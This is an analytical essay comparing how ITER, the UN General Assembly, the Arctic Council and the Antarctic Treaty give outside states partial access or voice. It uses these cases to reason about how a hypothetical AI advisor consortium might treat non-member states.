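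Australia was the first non-member state to gain a technical role. Its fusion researchers had lobbied for closer involvement for decades before the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation (ANSTO), a federal research body, agreed to represent them. The Council approved the proposal in July 2016, and ANSTO signed in September (ITER, 2016). Australia offered expertise in materials, superconductors, plasma theory and diagnostics (the instruments that measure what happens inside the machine). In return, its researchers could join collaborations at ITER and contribute directly to the machine in a few areas. John Howard, who headed the plasma laboratory at the Australian National University, expected new opportunities for graduates and "a little more credibility" for the field at home, according to ITER's *Welcome Australia!* (2016).

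Kazakhstan's National Nuclear Center signed an agreement in June 2017 that gave ITER access to its KTM tokamak and help with diagnostics. In return, the centre gained an exchange of experts and a formal part in the project. KTM's vacuum vessel holds only 12.3 cubic metres, compared with ITER's 840, but its operators can replace the plates that face the hot fuel without letting air into the vessel, so they can test materials in quick succession (ITER 2017). ITER was also interested in Kazakhstan's minerals, especially beryllium, according to its press release of June 2017.

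Canada had the strongest bargaining position. ITER's main experiments will use deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, and tritium occurs naturally only in traces. The world has a few dozen kilograms of tritium, and Nuclear Engineering International reported that ITER's experiments would consume all of it. The main source is the Candu reactor, a Canadian design, and 19 of the 31 in operation were in Canada. South Korea and Romania also had Candu reactors, but ITER needed an agreement with Canada before those countries could pass on the technology.

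The Canadian government signed an agreement with ITER in October 2020. It sets the terms on which Canada supplies tritium and related equipment and technology, and brings Canadian tritium specialists into the project. In 2001, when the only members were Europe, Russia and Japan, a group of Canadian businesses, academics and trade unions offered to build ITER in Canada, but the members chose another site.

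Thailand has worked through a member, China. In September 2026 the Thailand Institute of Nuclear Technology signed a cooperation agreement with China's Southwestern Institute of Physics, which has developed more than 20 fusion devices, according to World Nuclear News' *China sets out fusion progress, collaboration opportunities* (2026). ITER's list of its agreements does not include a Thai institute. Working with a Chinese laboratory can give Thai researchers training and experience, but the limits on licensing prevent China from freely sharing ITER's inventions with them.

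None of these partners gained a seat on the Council, which only members' representatives hold. All seven members would have to ratify an amendment to give anyone else a vote. ITER's descriptions of the agreements do not mention a right to attend Council meetings either. The partners have access to parts of the project but lack the partial voice in its governing body that CERN's associate members have.

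### Switzerland and the United Kingdom

A European state outside the EU can take part in ITER on much better terms than Canada if the EU lets it share Euratom's membership. Switzerland had this arrangement from the beginning, and Article 21 extends the treaty to it by name. The Swiss worked through Fusion for Energy, the agency in Barcelona that manages Europe's contribution. According to Salzarulo's *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026), they belonged to the agency from its foundation in 2007, although ITER dates their participation in the project from 2014.

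Switzerland lost its place in ITER from 2021 to 2025, and ITER generally stopped making new contracts with Swiss citizens and companies during that time. The losses could be substantial for a country with a specialised engineering industry, since Fusion for Energy spent nearly €5.6 billion between 2018 and 2024. Switzerland still had useful facilities to offer, including the Swiss Plasma Center and a test facility called Falcon, but they were not enough to keep its place.

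Switzerland's return to ITER depended on a wider settlement with the EU. On 10 November 2025 the two signed an agreement on research programmes, which the Swiss government described as part of a larger package. ITER (2025) announced that from 1 January 2026 Swiss nationals could again apply for its posts and Swiss firms could again bid for its contracts. Swiss firms and researchers now compete on the same footing as those in EU countries, according to Fusion for Energy's *Welcome back Switzerland in F4E!*.

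Switzerland also has a seat on the agency's Governing Board, its highest decision-making body. It still has no seat of its own on the ITER Council, but it can help decide how Europe delivers nearly half of the project. That probably gives it more influence than Canada, whose reactors ITER needs for fuel. A small state might similarly enter an AI advisor consortium by sharing a regional bloc's membership. It would pay less than a full member, but it could lose access to the AI advisor in a dispute with the bloc over trade or migration.

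The United Kingdom lost the same route and decided not to return. It left the EU and Euratom on 31 January 2020, and an agreement that December provided a temporary framework for cooperation. Britain was to associate with Euratom and continue in ITER through Fusion for Energy, the only way open to it according to Fusion for Energy's *Post Brexit*. The two sides did not complete the association, and British firms could not bid for ITER contracts in the meantime. British staff could stay, but the ITER Council had to approve their contract renewals.

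The delay made membership less valuable. In a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the British government argued that any deal would have to reflect the lasting effect of two years without access to the research programme or to ITER contracts. On 7 September 2023 it announced that it would rejoin Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, but stay out of Euratom and instead spend up to £650 million by 2027 on a domestic fusion programme. According to the European Commission's statement, quoted by ITER (2023), Britain had concluded that its industry's long absence could not be reversed.

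British industry supported the decision, but partly because it had already missed the best contracts. Nick Walkden of the Fusion Industry Association told Science|Business that ITER had awarded many high-value contracts during the three years when British firms could not bid. If they had been able to keep bidding, he added, "the decision might have been very different". The association still wanted a direct relationship with ITER, according to a statement published by the Science Media Centre.

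The UK Atomic Energy Authority, the government's fusion research body, suggested Australia's agreement as a possible model. Greg De Temmerman, a former coordinating scientist at ITER, pointed out that Britain would have no voice in the Council, where the EU had once represented it, and would have to negotiate for intellectual property project by project. Britain would also need Russia's consent at a time when it was supporting Ukraine against Russia. A member can use its veto for reasons unrelated to fusion, and an applicant cannot always overcome that by offering better science.

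The EU has continued to ask Britain back. Elena Righi, the head of Euratom research, urged Britain to take part from 2028, in World Nuclear News' *As JET's vital role celebrated ... could UK rejoin Euratom in 2028?*, but the government's reply was non-committal. By March 2026 the government had increased its own fusion commitment to more than £2.5 billion over five years, according to its strategy, *A new energy revolution* (2026). About £1.3 billion of that is for STEP, a prototype fusion power plant in Nottinghamshire. The strategy also relies on agreements with Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States.

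Some British work for ITER continues. By 2030, the Atomic Energy Authority plans to complete a contract for ITER's hot cell, a shielded area for handling radioactive parts. It has also signed a memorandum with an American laboratory at Princeton that includes work on ITER diagnostics, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Britain therefore sells services to the project and collaborates with one of its members while spending most of its fusion money on a machine it controls, an arrangement few states could afford.

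### What outsiders had to offer

Australia, Kazakhstan and Canada each gained entry by offering something specific that ITER could use. States that only wanted to learn had no general right to participate, and what a partner received depended more on its usefulness than on its size or need. The published agreements record only successful requests, so they cannot show how often a state with something useful to offer tried and failed to get one.

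Expertise did not protect Switzerland's or Britain's place in ITER, because access depended on a separate political relationship with the EU. Britain had contributed to ITER's robotic handling systems and was home to JET, the European tokamak that set a fusion energy record at the end of 2023. ITER could wait or find other suppliers for much of what the two countries provided, but tritium was much harder to replace.

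Canada did not get a vote in ITER, even though it had tritium to offer. Canada may have preferred this, since a seat might have cost it billions of euros and a supply agreement did not. A state can therefore hold something close to indispensable and still settle for a technical agreement.

The nearest equivalent for a state outside an AI advisor consortium would be a continuing supply of something the members needed, such as advanced chips or electricity for the data centres. A valuable dataset would give the state less leverage, because the members would no longer need the state once they had trained the model on the data. A chip-making state could ask for a guaranteed number of questions each year, with the right to stop deliveries if the consortium stopped answering. A state with only data to offer would do better to secure its access before handing the data over.

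## Observers at the UN General Assembly and the Arctic Council

Observers can have many written rights or very few. In the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, Palestine can now do almost everything a member can except vote. In the Arctic Council, a forum of the eight states with territory in the Arctic, observers attend most meetings but speak only if the chair lets them. Neither body charges observers a fee, whereas CERN expects an observer state to help pay for a major project.

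### How Palestine became an observer state

The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, has no provision for observers. The status grew out of practice, and the General Assembly can grant it or add to it by a vote. Full membership is much harder to obtain. The Security Council must first recommend the applicant, and any of its five permanent members can veto the recommendation. The Assembly then decides by a two-thirds majority.

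Palestine has made most of its progress at the UN in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer in 1974 and gave the Palestinian delegation some extra rights in 1998. On 29 November 2012 it voted 138 to 9, with 41 abstentions, to make Palestine a non-member observer state, a status that only the Holy See shares. The upgrade changed little in the Assembly itself, but it strengthened Palestine's claim to be a state, which helped it join treaties such as the one governing the International Criminal Court.

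On 18 April 2024, twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members supported Palestine's bid for full membership, but the United States vetoed it. The Assembly responded on 10 May by adopting resolution ES-10/23, *Admission of new Members to the United Nations* (2024), by 143 votes to 9 with 25 abstentions. The Assembly found Palestine qualified for membership, asked the Security Council to reconsider, and listed in an annex the additional rights Palestine would have from that September.

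The members narrowed the text before they voted. According to GPB, an American public broadcaster, the final draft no longer put Palestine "on equal footing with member states". Because Russia was worried about Kosovo and China about Taiwan, the Assembly also specified that it was acting "on an exceptional basis and without setting a precedent". A consortium might similarly hesitate to give one outside state generous terms, since others could then ask for them too.

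### What Palestine can do in the Assembly

In the United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolution ES-10/23* (2024), the Secretary-General explained how each right would work. Palestine's delegates now sit among the members in English alphabetical order, with three seats and three more behind them. The seating is largely symbolic, but most of the other rights affect what the delegation can do.

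The Palestinian delegation was already among the first to speak on the agenda item about Palestine. On subjects outside the Middle East, it used to wait until every member state on the list had spoken, but it now speaks in the order in which it signs up. It may also speak for a group of states, and is then listed among the representatives of major groups. It may explain a group's vote, unless the ballot was secret, and use the right of reply on a group's position.

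Palestine can submit, orally introduce and co-sponsor proposals and amendments on any subject, for itself or on behalf of a group. Associate members of CERN have no such right. Palestine can also raise points of order, challenge the presiding officer's rulings, move to adjourn or close a debate, and ask the Assembly to vote on a proposal, although it cannot vote itself.

Palestine can propose items for the agenda of the General Assembly's regular sessions. Getting an item onto the agenda of a special session is harder, because the provisional agenda contains only the items in the request for the session, and Palestine cannot make such a request. It has to persuade a state that is requesting a session to include its item.

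A Palestinian delegate can serve as President of the General Assembly, or as chair, vice-chair or rapporteur of a Main Committee, one of the six committees that prepare most of the Assembly's resolutions. Palestine itself can serve as one of the Assembly's vice-presidents. It can also take part in UN conferences open to all member states on the same terms as those states, including in any votes.

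Palestine still has no vote in the Assembly, even in elections. It also cannot stand for election to other UN organs, such as the Security Council or the Economic and Social Council. The Secretary-General noted that the resolution had left its status as a non-member observer state unchanged. Having no vote also weakens Palestine in ordinary diplomacy, since governments often trade support for each other's candidates and Palestine has no vote to offer.

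### What Palestine has done with these rights

Palestine soon used its new right to submit proposals. In September 2024, it and 29 member states submitted a revised draft resolution, *Illegal Israeli actions in Occupied East Jerusalem*, on the International Court of Justice's opinion that Israel's continued presence in the occupied territory was unlawful. The General Assembly adopted it by 124 votes to 14, with 43 abstentions. The 29 states could have submitted the same text without Palestine, so the new right probably affected who led the effort more than its result.

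Palestine's lack of a vote has not changed the Assembly's decisions either. On 1 December 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the peaceful settlement of the question of Palestine by 151 votes to 8, with 17 abstentions, according to Ammon News' *UN General Assembly adopts Palestine resolution with 151 votes in favor*. Riyad Mansour, who spoke for Palestine, still had the title of Permanent Observer. Palestine's vote would not have changed the result, and Israel can disregard such resolutions however large the majority, because they are only recommendations. A vote would matter much more in a consortium of twenty states that decided who could use an AI advisor, so the Assembly's generosity to Palestine may be a poor guide to how much a consortium's members would concede.

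Even an observer whose status is well protected needs to be able to get to the meetings. In September 2026 the United States, which hosts the UN's headquarters, decided to bar the Palestinian delegation from attending the new session in New York, according to WAFA's *152 countries reject US decision to bar Palestinian delegation* (2026), a report by the Palestinian news agency. Gulf Times' *UN General Assembly votes in favor of allowing Palestinian participation* (2026) reports that the Assembly voted by 152 to 3, with 4 abstentions, to allow Palestine to participate in the session. The country hosting an AI advisor consortium's meetings could likewise refuse visas to an outside state's delegates or engineers. A right to take part remotely, included in the rules from the beginning, would offer some protection.

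Palestine still seeks full membership, largely because it wants recognition as an equal state, which speaking rights cannot provide. Its dissatisfaction is therefore weak evidence of how Canada or Brazil would regard a similar seat. The Holy See has chosen to remain an observer, partly to protect its neutrality.

### The Arctic Council's rules for observers

The Arctic Council has dealt mainly with environmental protection and sustainable development since 1996. Its members are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States, which make all decisions by consensus. Six organisations of Arctic Indigenous peoples, known as Permanent Participants, have no vote but have a right to full consultation. By 2024 the Council also had 38 observers, including 13 states: China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Spain,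 Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These states cannot become members because membership is only for Arctic states.

The rules that the Arctic Council (2013) adopted at Kiruna in Sweden contain seven criteria for admitting observers. The members consider how far an applicant:

1. supports the Council's objectives;
2. recognises the Arctic states' sovereignty and jurisdiction in the region;
3. accepts that the law of the sea and other existing law provide a solid basis for managing the Arctic Ocean;
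4. respects the values, interests and culture of Indigenous peoples and other inhabitants;
5. has shown that it is willing and can afford to support the work of Indigenous organisations;
6. has relevant interests and expertise;
7. has shown that it can support the Council's work, including by helping to bring Arctic concerns to global bodies.

The Arctic Council's second and third criteria require an applicant to accept the Council's position on who governs the Arctic and under what law, which are the questions it might most want to dispute. A consortium could similarly require an outside state to accept its exclusive control of the AI advisor before giving it a seat. The state could then speak, but it would already have conceded the main point.

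An observer at the Arctic Council has far fewer rights than Palestine has in the General Assembly. It also has fewer than the Council's Permanent Participants, whose role shows that the Council can give a strong voice to parties without a vote.

| | Palestine in the General Assembly | Permanent Participant in the Arctic Council | Observer in the Arctic Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Among the members | At the main table | Beside the main table |
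| Speaking | In the order in which it asks | Before observers | If the chair allows it, after members and Permanent Participants |
| Proposals | Submits its own | Submits its own | Projects only, through a member or Permanent Participant |
| Agenda items | May propose them | May propose them | No right to propose them |
| Points of order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote | No, except at many UN conferences | No | No |

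The Arctic Council's observer manual covers its subsidiary bodies, mainly the six working groups that carry out most of its projects. The chair should send observers an invitation and the final agenda at least 30 days before a meeting. Observers receive the same documents as the other delegations, except those the Council restricts to members and Permanent Participants. The chair may allow them to speak, submit written statements and supply other documents. The rules provide only for written statements at the ministerial meetings, normally held every two years. The members' heads of delegation can also meet privately at any time.

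Observers can propose projects only through a member or Permanent Participant. Their combined contributions to a project may not exceed what the members provide unless the Senior Arctic Officials, who represent the members between ministerial meetings, agree otherwise. If the members put $300,000 into a study of shipping, for example, all the observers together could add no more than $300,000. The cap keeps a rich observer such as China or Japan from taking over a project by paying for it. It also prevents observers from paying for a project that the members do not want to fund.

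Observers have to keep justifying their seats at the Arctic Council. The Council asks for an update on their activities before each ministerial meeting. Every four years they should also confirm that they still want the status, and the members then review them. The Council's *Reporting template 2019-2021* (2023) covers their contributions since the last report, particularly to working-group projects, and their work with Permanent Participants. The status lasts only while the ministers agree on it, so any one of the eight members can end it. Palestine's rights at the General Assembly are safer because no single state could cancel them.

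In practice, the Council had never revoked an observer's status by April 2015, as the political scientist Sebastian Knecht noted in The Arctic Institute's *New Observers Queuing Up* (2015). Knecht thought it should expel observers that contributed nothing, to make room for others. That October the Senior Arctic Officials instead added to the manual a framework for increasing observers' participation and commitment. In *Procedural reform at the Arctic Council* (2016), Knecht described this as an essential step in improving working relations with observers.

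### How often observers attend

Knecht also compiled a dataset of attendance by members, Permanent Participants and observers at ministerial meetings, meetings of Senior Arctic Officials and meetings of subsidiary bodies from 1998 to 2015. Knecht's *The politics of Arctic international cooperation* (2016) reported that attendance varied greatly with the level of the meeting and the type of participant, and that admitting more observers did not necessarily mean more of them attended. Knecht concluded that the political argument over new observers was out of proportion to how often observers attended.

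Ykema's (2017) master's thesis, *Participation of Non-Arctic States in the Arctic Council*, extended the figures to May 2017, added three more bodies, removed meetings with incomplete records, and counted each state's attendance only from its admission. That left 170 meetings for the longest-standing observer states and 62 for the six that joined in 2013. South Korea attended 65 per cent, or about 40 of its 62 meetings. The other eleven observer states attended between 25 and 48 per cent, and the average for all twelve was 36 per cent. Long experience did not guarantee commitment, as Knecht and Keil found in *Exploring Different Levels of Stakeholder Activity in International Institutions*. They called Germany, an observer since 1998, a "late bloomer" in the working groups, and South Korea, admitted in 2013, an "overachiever".

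Observer states most often attended the ministerial meetings and the meetings of Senior Arctic Officials, where they could contribute least. Knecht wrote for The Arctic Institute that observers could have a say at these meetings only in the corridors and during coffee breaks, while many seldom came to the working groups, where they could contribute. For a foreign ministry, being seen at a ministerial meeting and meeting Arctic ministers there may be reason enough to attend. Average attendance understates some observers' commitment, because most concentrate on one or two of the six working groups. A state could attend every meeting on shipping and still have a low average.

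Attendance by organisations is just as uneven. Tsaritova's *Non-state observers in the Arctic Council* counts who attended twelve meetings of the working group on the marine environment from 2016 to 2021. The World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) attended eleven, the Circumpolar Conservation Union ten and the UN Environment Programme nine, while several others came once. Numbers peaked at ten in September 2020, when the group first met online. This suggests that the high cost of travelling to Arctic towns had kept some observers away.

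The fullest record now, in Ivanova's (2026) *Actor participation in the Arctic Council, 1998–2025*, covers 171 meetings. Ivanova rebuilt the data from official reports and found a few errors in Knecht's, such as the omission of WWF from the record of a 1999 meeting. The new dataset also includes outsiders who attended before they became observers. China had attended meetings of Senior Arctic Officials since November 2007 and Japan since November 2009, although neither became an observer until 2013. Observer status then gave them a standing invitation, which the officials could still withdraw.

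### How outside states judge the seat

In May 2013 the Council admitted China, India, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as observers. Ykema found that South Korea's plan for 2013 to 2017 relied almost entirely on the Council to achieve its Arctic goals, which included cooperation, research and new business. Japan attended more meetings than most observers but also stressed the importance of taking part in other forums. In 2015 Singapore hosted a meeting of one such forum, the Arctic Circle, a conference that began in Iceland and is open to almost anyone interested in the region.

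When Ykema examined their documents, China, India and Singapore had not publicly given an opinion of the Council, and none had an official Arctic policy. China published one in 2018 and India in 2022. In its 2020 observer report to the Council, China described helping to draft and carry out a plan to protect Arctic migratory birds, and holding symposiums with Nordic researchers. Its reports do not show it leading a project.

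Ykema found that several observers had argued for a larger role for non-Arctic states and for admitting the EU. *Arctic governance in the face of climate change* describes the broader objection that, because climate change in the Arctic affects the whole world, a forum dominated by Arctic states should no longer govern the region. An observer cannot easily pursue that argument inside the Council, because it had to recognise the Arctic states' jurisdiction to be admitted. States have kept applying anyway. Chater (2016), in *Explaining Non-Arctic States in the Arctic Council*, concluded that observers were weak actors there but that the status still attracted them. Observer status can be worth having even if it brings states little power, since it requires little of them, particularly when their rivals already have it.

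The EU has waited longest for a decision, as the Arctic Council put off its application in 2009, 2011 and 2013. Canadian leaders were the main opponents in 2013, according to Scientific American's *The Future of the Arctic Is Global*, although the Council received the request "affirmatively". Canada's dispute with the EU was over a ban on commercial seal products. They had settled it by 2015, but the EU had by then imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, and Knecht expected Russia to object next. Britain would also have faced a possible Russian objection at ITER, where Russia has a veto.

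As of April 2026 the EU had never officially become an observer at the Arctic Council, but Ivanova found that the Council had let it into most meetings on an ad hoc basis. The EU has therefore had much of what an official observer gets, except the standing invitation. Official observer status would matter more in an AI advisor consortium if it came with a right to submit questions, because a state could not get that right by attending meetings as a guest.

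Disputes among the members can also make an observer seat less useful. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven members stopped taking part in the Arctic Council's meetings, and its work resumed only in stages. Observers had no vote on the pause. Ivanova reported that ministers and Senior Arctic Officials could not meet in the usual way during Norway's chairship from 2023 to 2025, so attention shifted towards working groups and task forces. Observers had the most opportunity to contribute in these groups, but the meetings they had attended most often were the political ones that were disrupted. Some participants turned to direct talks between governments and to conferences such as Arctic Frontiers.

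### Whether working groups give observers influence

Defenders of the observer seat often argue that a state can gain influence without a vote by doing useful work in the working groups, and their best-known example is mercury. In 2000 the Arctic Council asked the UN Environment Programme, one of its observers, to begin a global assessment of mercury pollution. The programme and the Council's monitoring group then produced joint reports on the harm to Arctic people and wildlife, which informed the negotiations for the Minamata Convention, the 2013 treaty on mercury. But this work mostly helped the Arctic states influence the rest of the world. The programme was valuable to them because it could take their concern to a global negotiation, and a typical observer state is not in a comparable position.

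There is some evidence of influence in the other direction. Tsaritova cites Wehrmann's research on WWF and the Circumpolar Conservation Union, which found that observers had some influence on agendas and policy content, though the amount varied. States can also offer expertise. In 2013 Singapore, then a new observer, asked to attend a meeting of the working group on emergencies to share what it had learned from an oil spill in its waters, and the group agreed.

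Leading a project would be stronger evidence, but observers seldom do so. Polar Connection's *Trends Among the Arctic Council Observers, 2015-2017* found only one observer leading a project, the Nordic Environment Finance Corporation, and described it as an extension of the Nordic members. In their reports to the Council, no observers described leading or sponsoring a project in 2016, but six did in 2018 and nine in 2020. The only states among them were Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Council had about 100 projects under way at the time. Iceland and Canada co-sponsored the British project, which was on marine tourism. A South Korean institute helped lead another on involving observers more closely in work on shipping.

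None of these projects clearly conflicted with a member's aims. Observers may have shared the members' aims, but the rules would produce the same pattern even if they did not, since a project that a member opposed would probably never start. The observers also wrote the reports while their status was under review, so they had good reason to emphasise cooperation and little reason to list proposals that members had rejected.

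High attendance does not prove influence either. Ykema found that meeting reports usually noted only that an observer was present or had given a short update. South Korea attended far more meetings than Spain or India, but the records do not show whether it changed more decisions. Even the observers could not always tell whether they had any influence, and in the shipping project they asked for a more transparent process that would show them whether their recommendations were contributing to decisions.

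There is evidence that observers can improve a working group's data and sometimes its proposals, especially when they know something the members do not, but no good evidence that they can overcome a member's objection. For example, engineers from an outside state who helped test an AI advisor might find that it misjudged crop yields in their region, and the members would probably be glad to correct the error. The engineers would be much less likely to persuade the members to block answers that could endanger outside states if a member wanted those answers for its own military.

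## The Antarctic Treaty: parties without a vote

The Antarctic Treaty's written rules are more open than the Arctic Council's, since a state that joins without a vote can earn one by doing research on the continent. Brazil, China and India earned votes this way in the 1980s, while Malaysia was leading a campaign at the UN against the treaty. Canada and Belarus have been trying to get a vote for years without success.

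Twelve states signed the treaty in 1959. It reserves the area south of latitude 60°S for peaceful purposes and scientific cooperation, and leaves unresolved the territorial claims that seven of the twelve had made there.

### Two tiers and the entry test

Any UN member may join the treaty without anyone's permission. It then becomes a non-consultative party, which is bound by the treaty but has no part in decisions. The consultative parties make those. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) reports that the treaty has 29 consultative and 29 non-consultative parties. The consultative parties are the twelve original signatories and 17 states that joined later and gained consultative status.

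The consultative parties meet every year and decide by consensus, so promotion to consultative status gives a state a veto. In May 2026 an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, but China and Russia opposed the proposal and it failed, according to the Lowy Institute's *Antarctic diplomacy hits another iceberg*. Binding measures also need the later approval of every consultative party's government. The treaty handbook *Operation of the Antarctic Treaty System* reports that by 2001 no recommendation adopted after 1981 had every government's approval.

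Non-consultative parties may attend the annual meetings and present information papers, but the working papers that propose specific actions or measures come from consultative parties, according to The Strategist. Non-consultative parties have a larger role in the Committee for Environmental Protection, which advises the annual meeting. They made up at least 13 of the committee's 42 members in 2023. Many make little use of their right to attend the annual meetings, and only 15 of the 29 came to the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Host Country Communiqué* (2026). States outside the treaty see much less of the meetings, because under the rules all sessions except the opening one are private unless the meeting decides otherwise. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that changing this would take the votes of 20 consultative parties.

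To gain a vote, a state must show its interest in Antarctica by "conducting substantial scientific research activity there". The treaty gives two examples, setting up a station and sending an expedition, but does not define "substantial" or specify who decides. A state that gained its vote this way could in theory lose it if it stopped doing research, while the original signatories keep theirs whether or not they do any.

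The treaty sets no price for promotion, but the research can be expensive. According to Pannatier's *Acquisition of consultative status under the Antarctic Treaty* (1994), until 1990 the consultative parties in practice expected applicants to have a permanent station, a heavy cost for a developing country. They turned Ecuador down in 1989, then promoted it in November 1990, after it had opened a station that March. Applicants tended to build where access was easiest, so stations crowded the South Shetland Islands, which was bad for the environment and did little for science. The Netherlands won promotion in 1990 without a station of its own, although it planned to rent much of a Polish one.

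Ferrada observes that the parties now seem to consider a wider range of evidence, including an applicant's publications, its transport and equipment, and its cooperation with other countries. An applicant must also have joined the treaty's environmental protocol. A consortium that awarded votes for AI research would favour states that already had good laboratories. States that needed the AI advisor because they had no such laboratories would find it hardest to qualify.

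### Malaysia's campaign at the UN

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, raised the question of Antarctica in the UN General Assembly on 29 September 1982. Governments had just finished negotiating a convention that put the deep seabed under international management. Mahathir proposed that the UN administer Antarctica too, or that the states already there hold it in trust for all nations.

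According to Hayashi's *The Antarctica Question in the United Nations* (1986), at a summit in New Delhi in March 1983 Malaysia persuaded the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, to call for a UN study of Antarctica. On 11 August, Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda formally asked the General Assembly to put Antarctica on its agenda. The consultative parties opposed the request but did not force a vote, and that December the Assembly commissioned the study.

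Malaysia objected to having two tiers. It called them undemocratic, argued that most states could not afford the research required for a vote, and questioned whether any group of countries had the right to appoint itself manager of a continent. The consultative parties replied that any state could join the treaty and that replacing it would be dangerous. Pannatier also defended restricting the vote, arguing that states with direct experience of Antarctica had managed it well. The lawyer Lucius Caflisch thought this might have justified the tiers when the parties dealt mainly with science, but not once they were making environmental rules. States outside an AI advisor consortium could similarly argue that paying for the system might entitle members to run it, but not to decide alone about risks to everyone else.

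The consultative parties made several concessions during these years. They first invited the non-consultative parties to their meetings in 1983 and made the invitation permanent in 1985. Pannatier attributes the change to the growing number of non-consultative parties and their wish for closer involvement, so Malaysia's campaign may not have been the main cause.

The consultative parties also promoted some of the largest developing countries. Brazil and India joined the upper tier on 12 September 1983, and China and Uruguay on 7 October 1985. India had acceded to the treaty only on 19 August 1983, eight days after Malaysia's formal request to the General Assembly, and joined the upper tier 24 days later. Neither Brazil nor India had a station when the consultative parties considered their applications.

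Outsiders gradually received more information, but not enough to satisfy all of them. The record of the 1989 United Nations debate includes a call for greater access to information about activities, negotiations and agreements. By 2005 the consultative parties were supplying the information for the Secretary-General's regular report to the Assembly, *Question of Antarctica* (2005).

In 1984 Malaysia proposed a special committee to follow up the UN study but could not get the Non-Aligned Movement's support, mainly because of India, which chaired the movement, and Argentina, an original signatory of the treaty. The dispute sharpened in 1985, when the Organisation of African Unity declared Antarctica the common heritage of mankind. The sixteen consultative parties then met privately in New York to plan how to stop the Non-Aligned Movement from passing a similar motion, according to NZPA-AAP's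 *Ice partners form strategy*. Later that year the General Assembly gave up on unanimous agreement and adopted three resolutions by large majorities, as Beck (1986) reported in *Antarctica at the United Nations, 1985*.

According to Beck's *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005* (2006), the General Assembly discussed Antarctica every year at first, then every two years, and finally every three. In 2005, acting on amendments Malaysia itself had proposed, it left the subject off its agenda for 2008 and stopped asking for reports. Beck's *Antarctica and the United Nations* concludes that Malaysia's campaign mainly reaffirmed the system the country had wanted to replace.

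Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 as a non-consultative party, and it still has no vote. Business Today's *Our Antarctic Legacy And The Spirit Of Merdeka* (2026) presents Malaysian polar research as a continuation, through science, of the country's campaign over who should have a voice in Antarctica.

### Why the challenge faded

The invitation to meetings probably explains little. It was open only to states that had joined the treaty, and Malaysia stayed out until 2011. The dispute at the UN worsened in the year the consultative parties made the invitation permanent. Attending meetings without a vote may have helped keep existing non-consultative parties loyal. Sweden, for example, praised the treaty's stability in the 1984 debate. But Sweden had joined only that year, so it presumably thought well of the treaty already, and it became a consultative party in 1988.

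There is better evidence that promoting critics weakened the campaign. India hosted the summit that backed Malaysia in March 1983. A year later, as a consultative party, it helped stop the same movement from backing Malaysia again. Pannatier interprets the promotion of Brazil and India as a response to complaints that the upper tier was exclusive. Their research programmes were well below the standard of those of Poland and West Germany, the first two states promoted, which suggests that the consultative parties had relaxed the requirements. Of the 18 promotions since 1959, 13 came between 1983 and 1990, when criticism at the UN was strongest.

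Promotion also made the consultative parties more representative. In 2021 they accounted for 55 per cent of the world's population, according to the Antarctican Society's *Membership growth in the Antarctic Treaty*, but without China and India the figure would have been only about 20 per cent. Still, the Assembly passed the 1985 resolutions after India had changed sides. India's government may also have come to prefer the treaty before applying, in which case promotion did not change its mind.

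Mining was another source of conflict. The consultative parties began negotiating rules for it in June 1982, three months before Mahathir's speech, and reserved the decisions for themselves. The Christian Science Monitor's *Small nations protest bigger-power claims to Antarctica's riches* reported in 1984 that some experts thought extraction might be technically possible within five to ten years. The parties completed a minerals convention in 1988 but never brought it into force. In 1991 they instead signed the environmental protocol, which bans mining.

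After the ban, outside states had less reason to fear that the consultative parties would divide up Antarctica's minerals without them. But Beck (1994) found in *The United Nations and Antarctica 1993* that the controversy at the UN continued in late 1993. African states had a separate grievance until 1994, because South Africa's apartheid government held a consultative seat.

Malaysia's own interests also shifted, from replacing the treaty towards Antarctica itself. *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* (Tepper and Haward, 2005) connects the country's move from confrontation to cooperation with Vision 2020, Mahathir's national development programme, which increased Malaysian scientific interest in the region. In 2004, the year after he retired as prime minister, Mahathir recommended joining the treaty.

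Promotion probably did the most to contain the campaign in its early years, by depriving Malaysia of powerful allies. The mining ban then lowered the stakes, and Malaysia's growing research programme gave it a reason to cooperate. The consultative parties made these changes over the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate. An AI advisor consortium could similarly offer votes to a few of its most influential critics, but lowering the stakes would be harder because its members would have to give up advantages they already enjoyed, whereas the consultative parties gave up mining before anyone had started.

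### How promotion works now

The consultative parties promoted fifteen states between 1977 and 1990 but have promoted only three since: Bulgaria, Ukraine and Czechia. Fewer states may have wanted promotion once there was no prospect of mining. Ecuador and the Netherlands won promotion a year after the consultative parties first turned them down, but applicants can now wait far longer.

The legal basis for refusing a state consultative status is disputed. When Poland became the first applicant in 1977, Britain treated the decision as an admission, while the United States saw it as an acknowledgement that Poland had met the research requirement. The American view prevailed, but the consultative parties also required that they all agree. Shibata (2024), in *The law, politics and science in the Consultative Party acknowledgement process*, argues that a state has a legal right to the status once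 its research is substantial enough. In practice, any consultative party can refuse to agree that the research is sufficient.

Belarus and Canada have waited longest among the current applicants, and their strengths are almost opposite. The table shows the evidence they presented in 2023, taken from the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *ATCM XLV Final Report*, and later objections that Shibata and Ferrada describe.

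| | Belarus | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2019 | 2021 |
| Evidence of research | A station, 15 seasonal expeditions, several books and dozens of articles | About 1,500 journal articles and participation in international expeditions |
| Scientific objections | Doubts about quality and accessibility; little cooperation beyond Russia | Too little national activity in Antarctica; no dedicated infrastructure |
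| Main opponents | Ukraine and several Western states | Russia and China |
| Outcome in 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No consensus | No consensus |

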